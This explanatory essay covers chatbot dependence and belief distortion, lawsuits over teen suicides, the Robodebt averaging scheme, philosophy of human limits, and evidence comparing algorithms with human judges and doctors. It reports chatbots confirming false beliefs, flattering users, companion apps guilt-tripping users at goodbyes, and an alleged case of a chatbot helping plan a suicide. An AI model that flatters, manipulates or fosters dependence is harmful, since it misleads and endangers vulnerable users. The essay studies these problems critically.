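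- The chatbot may confirm a false belief, for example that the police are secretly following her.
- She may let it make her moral judgements, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
- She may let it act for her in matters that express her values, for instance by writing every message to someone she is dating.

Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a serious risk of distorting the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

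Fewer conversations contained signs that the harm had happened. Some users sent their partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and most of these users still believed the theories. The clearest cases of dependence were people who asked Claude what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first, and who worried about reaching their message limit.

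These figures are rough. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they mostly measured the potential for harm. They report that the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The true rate of harm could well be higher than the rate observed, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice harmed them.

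Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This is a problem for any company that trains its models on such ratings, because the training could encourage more of these conversations, just as it can teach a model to flatter. The ratings also make the moral question harder, because some people may want to hand over their decisions. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone can be a free and sensible choice, but the users who wrote "it wasn't me" had reason to think their own deference was not.

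### The lawsuits over users' deaths

Several families have sued chatbot companies after a relative's death. What they allege is disturbing, but an allegation is not a finding.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October, alleging that the app had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship and lacked proper safeguards for children. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this case and several brought by other families, so no court decided whether the app had caused his death.

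Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. In November, it responded that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk long before he used it, and that he had violated the terms of use by bypassing its safeguards. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed that month, four of them over deaths. At the start of 2026, no court had ruled on whether ChatGPT was to blame in any of these cases.

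Causation will be hard to prove or rule out, because suicide usually has several causes and people in distress may talk to a chatbot more. But the families don't have to show the chatbot was the only cause. Human limits are also relevant to OpenAI's defence, because a company that offers a chatbot to teenagers can expect some of them to ignore advice and break rules when they are desperate.

### Design choices and the new laws

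The lawsuits and the research point to much the same features, including agreeableness. In Sharma's data, Claude most often risked distorting people's beliefs by endorsing what they already thought, rather than by inventing something. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

The evidence on memory is more mixed. When Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot with access to their earlier conversations, they did not find it more appealing, though many people assume that a chatbot's memory makes users dependent on it. Memory may still deepen dependence in another way, because a user who switches to a rival chatbot has to start again without that history.

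A company that judges its product by how much time people spend on it has a reason to make leaving difficult. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that popular companion apps responded to more than a third of users' goodbyes with tactics such as making users feel guilty or hinting that they were about to miss something.

When a user is in danger, a chatbot has to recognise it, stop playing along and direct the person to human help. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, the kind that dependent users have. That October it estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

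New York and California were the first American states to regulate companion chatbots specifically:

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Telling users that it is an AI | At the start, and at least every three hours in a long conversation | If a reasonable person could mistake it for a human |
| Suicide and self-harm | A procedure for detecting signs of risk and referring users to crisis services | A published procedure for preventing harmful content and referring users to crisis services |
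| Known minors | No separate rules | A reminder every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexual content |
| Enforcement | State attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

The rules on suicide directly address the most serious danger, although a written procedure can still miss people at risk. The reminders seem less well targeted. They would help someone who had forgotten she was talking to an AI, but the people in Kirk's trial knew they were talking to one and became attached anyway.

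Neither law restricts flattery. An early version of California's bill would have banned unpredictable rewards that keep users coming back, but legislators removed that part. Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 went further than the American laws and would have forbidden companies to make emotional dependence a design goal. Character.AI also went further, barring under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025.

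The two state laws also leave companies free to withdraw a companion whenever they like. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research in which Replika users described intense feelings of loss after the company changed or ended their chatbot. *CoMPASS* (2026), which presents a test of whether chatbots encourage such attachments, cites similar grief among people who regard a chatbot as their partner. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o, which it had earlier had to make less sycophantic. So many users protested that OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. It did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. Some of those users may have been better off without the model in the long run, but removing it was bound to hurt them because they had come to depend on it while OpenAI was offering it.

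## Vulnerability, and whether human limits are defects

The people who grieved for a withdrawn chatbot had become vulnerable by using it. Other people are vulnerable before any system affects them, because they are ill, poor or very young. Philosophers disagree about whether this sets them apart from everybody else.

### Everyone's condition or some people's

Officials often use "vulnerable" for particular groups, such as children, refugees or the frail elderly. The label can direct help to people who need it, but it also implies that everyone else can manage alone. The legal theorist Martha Fineman (2008) rejected that implication in *The Vulnerable Subject*. Anyone can fall ill or lose a job, at any stage of life. In her view, people differ in how much they have to fall back on, such as savings, family and education, and the state strongly influences who has these things. She wants lawmakers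 to have in mind a person exposed to these risks rather than the self-sufficient adult of liberal political theory.

Alasdair MacIntyre (1999) reached a similar view in *Dependent Rational Animals*. He complained that moral philosophers usually mention the sick and disabled only as people whom the healthy ought to treat kindly. But everyone starts life as a helpless infant and learns to reason independently only because others care for them and teach them. Most people will need care again later. MacIntyre concluded that a good life takes "virtues of acknowledged dependence", which include knowing how to receive help as well as give it.

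If everyone is vulnerable, the word won't help an agency with ten social workers decide whom to visit first. Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds call the vulnerability that everyone shares "inherent" and the vulnerability that circumstances create "situational". They call situational vulnerability "pathogenic" when it comes from injustice, abuse, or a measure that was meant to help. For example, a care home that locks its doors so that a confused resident won't get lost may also stop her from getting away from a carer who mistreats her.

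The philosopher Frédérick Armstrong (2017), in *An Extrinsic Dispositional Account of Vulnerability*, doubts that this division explains how one concept can refer both to a necessary fact about human beings and to a passing circumstance. He treats vulnerability as an extrinsic disposition, a tendency to come to harm that depends partly on a person's surroundings. This fits the effects of automation well. A woman who has lost her old payslips is in little danger while officials check her earnings with her employer. If the agency instead bills anyone who can't produce payslips, as Australia's government did with hundreds of thousands of people, she becomes vulnerable without having changed.

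### How averaging invents a debt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Robodebt scheme compared the income people had declared while on benefits with what their employers had reported to the tax office. Where the figures didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the Department of Human Services spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and recalculated the benefit. But the benefit legally depended on what the person had earned in each fortnight.

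To see what goes wrong, suppose a simplified benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, loses her job, and claims the benefit from January to June. She reports everything correctly. Her employer reports only that she earned $26,000 in the Australian financial year, which starts in July.

| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
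|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight, July to December | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Earnings per fortnight, January to June | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, January to June | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

The department also added a 10% penalty, so she would get a bill for $6,435. Deanna Amato, whose court case eventually forced the government to give way, had worked full-time for half a financial year and then become a student.

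Averaging can also create a false debt for someone who claims the benefit all year. If a casual worker earns $1,600 every other fortnight and nothing in between, she is due $500 in each of the 13 fortnights without earnings and nothing in the others, or $6,500 in total. Averaging gives her earnings of $800 and a benefit of $150 in all 26 fortnights, or $3,900, so she seems to owe $2,600. This happens because her benefit can't fall below zero in a good fortnight, but averaging moves some of those earnings into the bad fortnights, where they reduce it. The error can go the other way when earnings are very low. Someone who earned $200 every other fortnight and nothing in between would seem to have received too little.

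The method is safe only for people whose earnings hardly vary, which is true of very few recipients. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the government's data for the Royal Commission into the scheme, gave the figures in an article for Austaxpolicy. Among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over the financial year. Of those whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it differed from their average by more than $200 a fortnight.

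### Moving the burden of proof

The department already matched tax and benefit records before Robodebt, reviewing about 20,000 files a year that it considered most likely to involve an overpayment. According to the Royal Commission's report, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints at length, an officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, require the employer to provide details. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week and expected the recipients to do the investigating.

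The department had some reason to ask recipients for evidence. People usually know better than the government when they worked, and tax offices also ask taxpayers for evidence. Some recipients had been overpaid, and the Commission accepted that errors in declaring irregular earnings could be hard to avoid. But a demand for evidence is reasonable only if people can be expected to have it. The department asked about earnings from as long as five years earlier, although its own website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients didn't want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. The department, unlike the recipients, had the legal power to get the records from employers.

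Many people never took part in the process. The department wrote to old postal addresses and to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. In its 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. If 1,000 people who owed nothing had received such a letter, and all 400 who replied had cleared themselves, the department would still have billed the other 600. Replying could also backfire, because some people confirmed their correct yearly earnings without any warning that the department would then average them. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to bill 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

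After taking advice on "behavioural insights", staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Nobody had tested the online screens on users. A healthy, organised person who was good with computers might have managed to respond in an evening, but someone who was homeless or severely depressed probably would not have. So even if averaging had produced false debts at random, those left uncorrected would have fallen mostly on the people least able to contest them.

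The department could put an indicator on the files of people it regarded as vulnerable, which was supposed to exclude them from the scheme or get them more help. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how staff applied these indicators inconsistently and the indicators often lapsed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that indicators no longer expire automatically and that staff speak to the person before removing one.

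Fineman's view explains why better indicators would not have been enough. The woman in the example doesn't need a label, since she is a capable adult who threw away some old payslips. A process that harms her is badly designed for nearly everyone. But some people also need help that most do not, such as home visits from a social worker, and an agency can't provide that without knowing who they are.

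All three of Mackenzie's kinds of vulnerability were involved. Anybody can forget or fall ill, and people who had recently been out of work were also short of money. The benefit system itself created the pathogenic vulnerability. It existed to protect people from poverty, but because they had once accepted its help, the department had a reason to pursue them and the means to deduct money from their current benefits or seize their tax refunds.

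Neglect was only part of what went wrong. The government's lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) reports that one official intentionally misled another department while it was preparing a Cabinet submission in 2015, and that a second intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, in 2017. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the four other people it investigated. Yet even if averaging had been legal and every official honest, the scheme would have demanded payslips that people had no reason to keep.

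The government had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) wrote that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people, about 381,000 of whom had paid at least part. He also noted many documented deaths connected to the debts.

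### Why the right of appeal changed so little

Anyone with a Robodebt could ask for a review and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, but most lacked contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected. A person first has to find out about the debt, realise that it is wrong, gather evidence, file an appeal and persuade someone with the power to cancel it. If 80% of the people who reach each step complete it, only about a third (0.8⁵) complete all five. Robodebt made several of the steps much harder than that. The notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, so a person could not easily discover the income averaging, let alone argue against it.

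People who appealed often won. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, reports that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted averaging in about 114. But 431 decisions is roughly one for every 1,000 people the government billed, and each usually helped only the person who brought the case.

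The rest did not learn of the rulings because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level. An appeal to the next level would probably have made a ruling public, but the department never appealed. In May 2018 somebody advised against one such appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department's lawyers had found no legal error in the rulings, yet the department kept averaging and did not mention the rulings in later cases. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the official in charge of internal reviews admitted she had never read an important ruling from 2017. The Canberra Times quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that this arrangement had shielded the government from bad publicity.

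Even going to a higher court did not guarantee a ruling. When a recipient named Masterton sued in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case before a judge could rule on averaging. The recalculation helped only her. The government did not concede until Amato's case that November, almost three years after newspapers began reporting false debts.

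A new tribunal has since replaced the old one. It must publish decisions on significant points of law or policy, and it can order an agency to attend a hearing. Kyrou, who headed the old tribunal when he described these changes, thinks they would have led it to act on Robodebt by March 2017. That seems plausible, although the changes still depend on somebody appealing first. Compensation also depended on people coming forward. Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), they had to register by 6 March 2026 to claim a share, though the court later admitted some latecomers. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants for the A$475 million, far fewer than the 433,000 people the government had billed. Some of the others may have had no claim or not wanted to make one, but people who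 missed letters about their debts may also have missed letters about compensation.

For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents who received childcare benefits as fraudsters. It often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a small error, so a parent who couldn't prove that she had paid the last €200 of her own share might have to repay €10,000. A learning algorithm helped to choose which applications officials checked, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The officials did not know why the algorithm had given someone a high risk score (Amnesty International, *Xenophobic Machines*, 2021). Parents could appeal to the country's highest administrative court, but until October 2019 it ruled that the law required the all-or-nothing repayments, even though they were ruining people. In Australia, appeals failed to change the system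 even when people won, because the department ignored the rulings. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

### Leo XIV on the value of limits

Losing a payslip is ordinary human behaviour, but Robodebt's 10% penalty rested on the assumption that anyone with a debt was at fault. It is possible to think that this was unfair and still regard forgetfulness as a defect that people would be better off without. Pope Leo XIV disputes that way of looking at human limits in *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching) of May 2026. The argument, in paragraphs 102 to 105 and 112 to 122, has roughly these steps:

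1. People often flourish through their limits, and not only in spite of them.
2. If people treat limits as defects, lives with more limits will seem to be worth less.
3. People who see some lives as worth less will design and use technology in ways that harm those who live them.
4. So design guided by the idea that limits are defects endangers the weak.

Leo also accepts that suffering should be relieved, so the argument is not an objection to painkillers or wheelchairs. It would be unfair to respond to it as if it were praise for pain.

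MacIntyre's account of childhood supports the first step, since infants' helplessness brings them the care from which they learn. Some evidence also suggests that outsiders misjudge lives with serious limits. In *The Disability Paradox* (1999), Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities, and 54% of those with moderate to serious disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent. But this is evidence that people can live well with a limit, not that they live well because of it, since some of them might have lived just as well, or better, without it.

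The second step is the most doubtful. It fails as logic because "worth less" can mean either being worse off or having lower moral status, and the first doesn't imply the second. A man with a broken leg is worse off than he was yesterday, but nobody thinks he matters less or has a weaker right to be rescued from a fire. Similarly, someone can think that blindness makes life harder and that blind people have the same moral status as everyone else.

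Treating a human limit as a defect can, in practice, lead a system to count a disabled person's life for less. Health economists often measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, which are the years it adds multiplied by a weight from 0 (no better than death) to 1 (full health). Suppose a hospital's program uses this measure to assign the last intensive-care bed, and either of two patients would live ten more years with it. One uses a wheelchair, and the program gives her years a weight of 0.7, so saving her counts as 7. The other patient's years get a weight of 1, so saving that patient counts as 10. The program would choose the other patient in every such comparison, even if everyone who worked on it sincerely believed that she mattered just as much.

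Setting her weight to 1 would make the two patients equal, but then an operation that let her walk again would count as no improvement. The hospital can instead use the 0.7 when deciding whether an operation would improve her life, and ignore it when deciding whether to save her life or somebody else's. This answers Leo's worry without denying that some limits make people worse off. But a programmer has to think of separating the two decisions, and a single score for everything is simpler to build.

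Robodebt offers some support for the third step. The Royal Commission contrasted two attitudes to people on benefits, seeing them as citizens whom the state should support willingly or as a "drag on the national economy", and took the scheme as an example of the second. That attitude would explain why nobody consulted welfare groups about how the scheme would affect people. But the officials and ministers seem to have looked down on recipients mainly because they cost money, and contempt for the weak can do great damage even when nobody believes that limits are defects.

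### The transhumanist reply

Transhumanists think people should be free to use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing. In *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tells of a dragon that eats ten thousand people every evening. Since nobody can kill it, people get used to it. The king's officials concentrate on delivering the victims efficiently, and wise men explain that being eaten is natural and gives life its meaning. When engineers work out how to kill the dragon, some people defend it. After its death, the king realises with horror how many people would have lived if the work had started sooner.

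The dragon in Bostrom's "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" stands for ageing and death. Bostrom argues that people find reasons to value a terrible thing when they believe they can't escape it, so consoling stories about a limit are weak evidence that it is good. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on testimony that people flourished through a limit, because those people had no chance to find out how they would have done without it.

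Bostrom and Toby Ord made a more general argument in *The Reversal Test* (2006). They suggest that anyone who thinks increasing a human capacity would be bad should ask whether reducing it would be good. Someone who objects to a drug that improves memory presumably doesn't want a drug that makes memory worse either, so they have to explain why the present level is about right. Without an explanation, the most likely cause of the objection is status quo bias, a preference for things as they are. In some cases there is a good explanation. The present level may have evolved because a higher one would have made something else worse, or the change itself may be too risky.

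The test works well against the claim that a particular limit is best left exactly where it is, but less well against the claim that a good life needs some limits. People can't be brave if nothing can hurt them, or generous if nobody needs anything. Someone who believes this can welcome better memories or longer lives and still deny that people would gain by removing every limit. Bernard Williams, who was not religious, argued in a 1973 essay on the Makropulos case that an endless life would eventually become unbearably tedious.

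But if the value lies in having some limits, this defence gives defenders of limits no reason to object to removing any particular one, since plenty would be left. For example, people would still have many occasions for courage in a world without dementia.

The fable also has a weakness, because it compares ageing to a dragon, an outside attacker that only kills, and so assumes from the start that ageing has no connection with anything worth having. Readers who think that the shape of a life, with its childhood and old age, is part of what makes it good will reject the comparison, though they should still be moved by the ten thousand deaths.

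Leo's concession about suffering also narrows the disagreement. Ageing causes enormous suffering through cancer, frailty and dementia, so anyone who wants to relieve suffering has reason to support much of the research that transhumanists want. Transhumanists can in turn accept that every person has equal standing. Bostrom argued in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that enhanced and unenhanced people could both have dignity. The two sides still disagree mostly about whether people should remove limits that cause no suffering, and about what would happen to those who couldn't afford to or didn't want to. For example, a society in which nearly everyone had perfect recall might well go back to demanding five-year-old payslips from everyone, including people without it.

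### Valuing a limit and designing for it

Designing for a human limit means accepting it as a fact for the time being, which doesn't require thinking it is good. An architect who puts a ramp beside the stairs only has to know that some people can't climb them and think that those people should be able to get in. Similarly, a welfare department can print a telephone number on its letters without deciding whether forgetfulness has a hidden value. Valuing a limit would give people a reason to keep it, but designing for one is compatible with hoping for a cure.

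Leo's argument runs from the value of limits to the protection of the weak, but much of that protection can stand on other ground:

| Conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Agencies should plan for people who forget, move house or fall ill | Facts about people, and a duty not to cause needless harm |
| People who can do less have an equal claim to protection | Equal moral status, which both religious and secular thinkers defend |
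| Some of the good things in life depend on limits | A disputed view of the good life, such as MacIntyre's |
| People should keep a limit that they want to remove and safely could | A much stronger view of the good life, or a religious belief about what human life is for |

The first two conclusions are enough to condemn Robodebt, and a transhumanist can accept both. For a Christian, equal moral status follows from the belief that God created every human being with the same dignity. Someone without that belief needs another basis for equal moral status. Fineman's work suggests one that even a fairly selfish person could accept, which is that anyone may one day be unable to find their payslips.

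The religious argument may add motivation. An official who sees dependence as a normal part of a good life will probably be quicker to ask how a letter will affect a confused old man than one who sees him as a problem to process. No study has measured this effect, and sympathetic officials can still write bad letters. The department could have learned how the letter affects people more reliably by giving it to twenty former recipients and watching what they did with it.

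## Whether fallible people should be taken out of decisions

A kind official still makes mistakes. If a program would make fewer, her kindness is little comfort to the people who lose their rent money because she decided instead. The evidence about tired reviewers and uncaught errors usually leads to calls for more time or better training, but it can also support having no reviewer at all. That argument goes like this:

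1. People judge inconsistently and with biases.
2. On some tasks, machines make fewer mistakes than people do.
3. On those tasks, people who can change a machine's answers usually make them worse.
4. So a rule that a person must decide causes extra mistakes, and other people suffer from them.

On this view, lawmakers who insist that a human make the decision neglect human limitations, just like a manager who gives one official 300 files a day.

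### Experts against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the modern debate in 1954 with *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared the predictions of experts and formulas given the same information, on questions with only a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will break parole.

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest study Meehl found. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about prisoners up for parole in Illinois, including their age and whether they had ever held a job. He scored each fact 0 or 1 and added up the scores. Of the 68 men who scored at least 16, only one committed another crime, while 19 of the 25 who scored below five did. Two prison psychiatrists also made predictions. When they predicted that a man would keep to his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time,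 compared with 86% for Burgess's method. When they predicted a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 51% for Burgess's method. His method did at least as well as either psychiatrist and made a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

Later research mostly supports this. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. According to Recht, experts did substantially better in fewer than 6% of the study's 136 comparisons, though nearly half were close to a tie.

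In one well-known experiment, untrained people predicted reoffending as accurately as an algorithm, which seemed to break the pattern of algorithms doing better. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment and got the same result, but found that algorithms were more accurate than people in three other datasets. The gap was especially large when people weren't told after each prediction whether they had been right, and judges seldom get such quick feedback.

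Recht argues that formulas win almost by definition under Meehl's rules. If 70% of prisoners with a certain record keep to their parole, a formula that predicts success for all of them is right 70% of the time. An expert who sees only the same record, and predicts success for a random 70% of them, is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). She can't beat the formula unless she knows something it leaves out. But this result depends on the rules, under which someone has to reduce each case to fixed data and a short list of outcomes, the future has to resemble the past, and only the average score counts.

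Meehl knew that experts sometimes have extra information. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but the professor has just broken his leg. Meehl argued that one can still count how often experts are right when they depart from the formula. With yes-or-no predictions, an override is right only when the formula is wrong, so overriding raises accuracy only in cases where the formula is wrong more than half the time. If a formula is right in 80% of cases, the expert must find cases where it errs more than 2.5 times as often as usual. If it is right in 98%, the expert must find cases where it errs more than 25 times as often as usual. Fewer people can do this as machines improve.

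### Noise

The expert in the parole example does badly partly because she treats identical cases differently. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) call this kind of variation "noise", as when two judges in the same courthouse give different sentences for the same crime. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* cites a study in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. Underwriters at an insurance company set prices for identical policies that differed by a median of 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. Executives in various industries had expected differences of about 10%.

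On his blog, Jason Collins notes that more experienced staff at two financial firms were no less noisy than their less experienced colleagues, and that the main remedy Kahneman and his co-authors proposed was to replace human judgement with algorithms. A simple algorithm returns the same answer every time. But The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* reports that he thought AI was not ready for many decisions, though he expected that people might eventually become unnecessary for them. AI has improved a great deal since then.

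Removing noise does not remove error. Statisticians often measure error by its average square, which breaks down as

average squared error = bias² + noise².

Suppose the right sentence for a crime is five years. Half the judges give two years and half give eight, so they have no bias but a noise of three years, and their mean squared error is 9. A program that always gives seven years has a squared error of 4. It is more accurate by this measure and treats everyone alike, but everyone spends two years too long in prison. However, a court that notices the program's bias can correct it for everyone at once, which it can't do with inconsistent judges.

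### Bail decisions in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) provides the most influential modern evidence for taking people out of decisions. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. The researchers trained an algorithm on New York City records to predict who would fail to come to court, which was the risk state law required judges to consider.

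The researchers could not simply compare the algorithm's choices with the judges', because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge may have jailed a defendant for a reason that isn't in the records, such as how he behaved in the courtroom, so released defendants with similar records may be a poor guide to what he would have done.

Their solution used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, although chance largely determines which judge gets which case. The method works like this, with made-up numbers for every 100 defendants:

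| | Jailed | Released | Fail to come to court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges | 10 | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judges | 20 | 80 | 15 |
| Lenient judges, then the algorithm jails ten more | 20 | 80 | 12 |

In the last row, the algorithm picks the ten riskiest people among the 90 whom lenient judges released. The behaviour of everyone in that group is on record, so the researchers don't have to guess it. The algorithm and the strict judges then jail the same number of people from similar groups, so the difference between 15 and 12 reflects how well they chose.

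This comparison only tests jailing more people, so it can't show what would happen if the algorithm made every decision from the start. To estimate that, Kleinberg and colleagues had to use the behavior of released defendants to predict how jailed defendants with similar records would have behaved, and they tested how the results would change if the jailed defendants were in fact riskier. Their main estimate was that the algorithm could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. The second figure is the stronger argument for taking humans out of the decision, because it means many people were in jail only because a human made the decision.

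That was a simulation, and real judges can override the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that judges' overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points compared with following the algorithm at the same release rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done no worse by flipping a coin.

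The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They seemed to be good at noticing relevant facts that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they put more weight on such facts, including a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances. The weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and they jailed more low-risk defendants after a different defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. A city that took every judge out of the process would lose the few who improve it. To identify them, it would have to track the results of their overrides, because their age, politics and experience would not help.

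### Whether people and machines do better together

A common reply is that nobody has to choose, since a person and a machine can work together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by pooling 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They reported effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

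| People with AI, compared with | Effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, when creating something such as a text or image | +0.19 |
| The better of the two, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better alone | −0.54 |

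So AI usually helped people, but people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, although results on those tasks differed reliably from results on decisions.

In one experiment in the collection, people and AI together did better than either alone only on the task where people were more accurate than the AI. When they had to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When they classified birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

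The 2024 result mainly concerns cases where a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, which made up more than 95% of the total. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI beforehand. Those did slightly better than either alone, but there were too few to be sure. The baseline, the better of the person or the AI alone, is also demanding, because a manager choosing between them may not know in advance which is better.

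Most of these experiments predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers on generative AI. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 effects, because few studies tested the AI by itself. The researchers' checks of the agents' work were also small. Studies that divided the work between people and AI had better results in the new data too, though they may have differed in other ways.

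### Doctors with and without AI

The case for taking people out of decisions has advanced furthest in medicine. In August 2026, Emanuel and Khosla argued in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that AI alone is likely to give better care on tasks such as diagnosis and choosing tests than either doctors or doctors with AI. They also argued that doctors who step in to correct the AI will probably make the care worse. Emanuel is a former White House health adviser, and Khosla is a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI.

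Two recent trials partly support them. In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with the doctor's. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they consulted the AI after forming their own view, and 85% when the AI answered first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not reliably different from the scores of doctors who used it, partly because the comparison included only 30 of its answers.

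In the trial, the doctors' answers also influenced the AI, even though the researchers had told it to ignore them. When the doctor answered first, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore ask the AI before showing it what the doctor thinks.

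The 2026 version of *First, do NOHARM*, by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, and cases adapted from real requests to specialists. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions by how much good or harm they would do. In the randomized part, 101 general physicians wrote better treatment plans with AI than without it. Even with AI, they scored below many AI systems working alone, often because they left out good advice the AI had given them.

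However, if the physicians had added all of the AI's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the AI's answers, because the physicians knew useful things that the AI had missed. The combination failed because of how the physicians used the AI. They exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case. The scoring may also have exaggerated the AI's lead, since it counted unstated steps as omissions, and a busy doctor may not write down advice she considers obvious.

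The AI systems were not safe on their own either. Following their recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, mostly because they omitted something important. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37%. If the doctor were removed, another AI could still check the recommendations. Wu and colleagues found that a second AI could reduce the harm if a strong model made the final check, and that models from different companies worked better together than one model checking itself.

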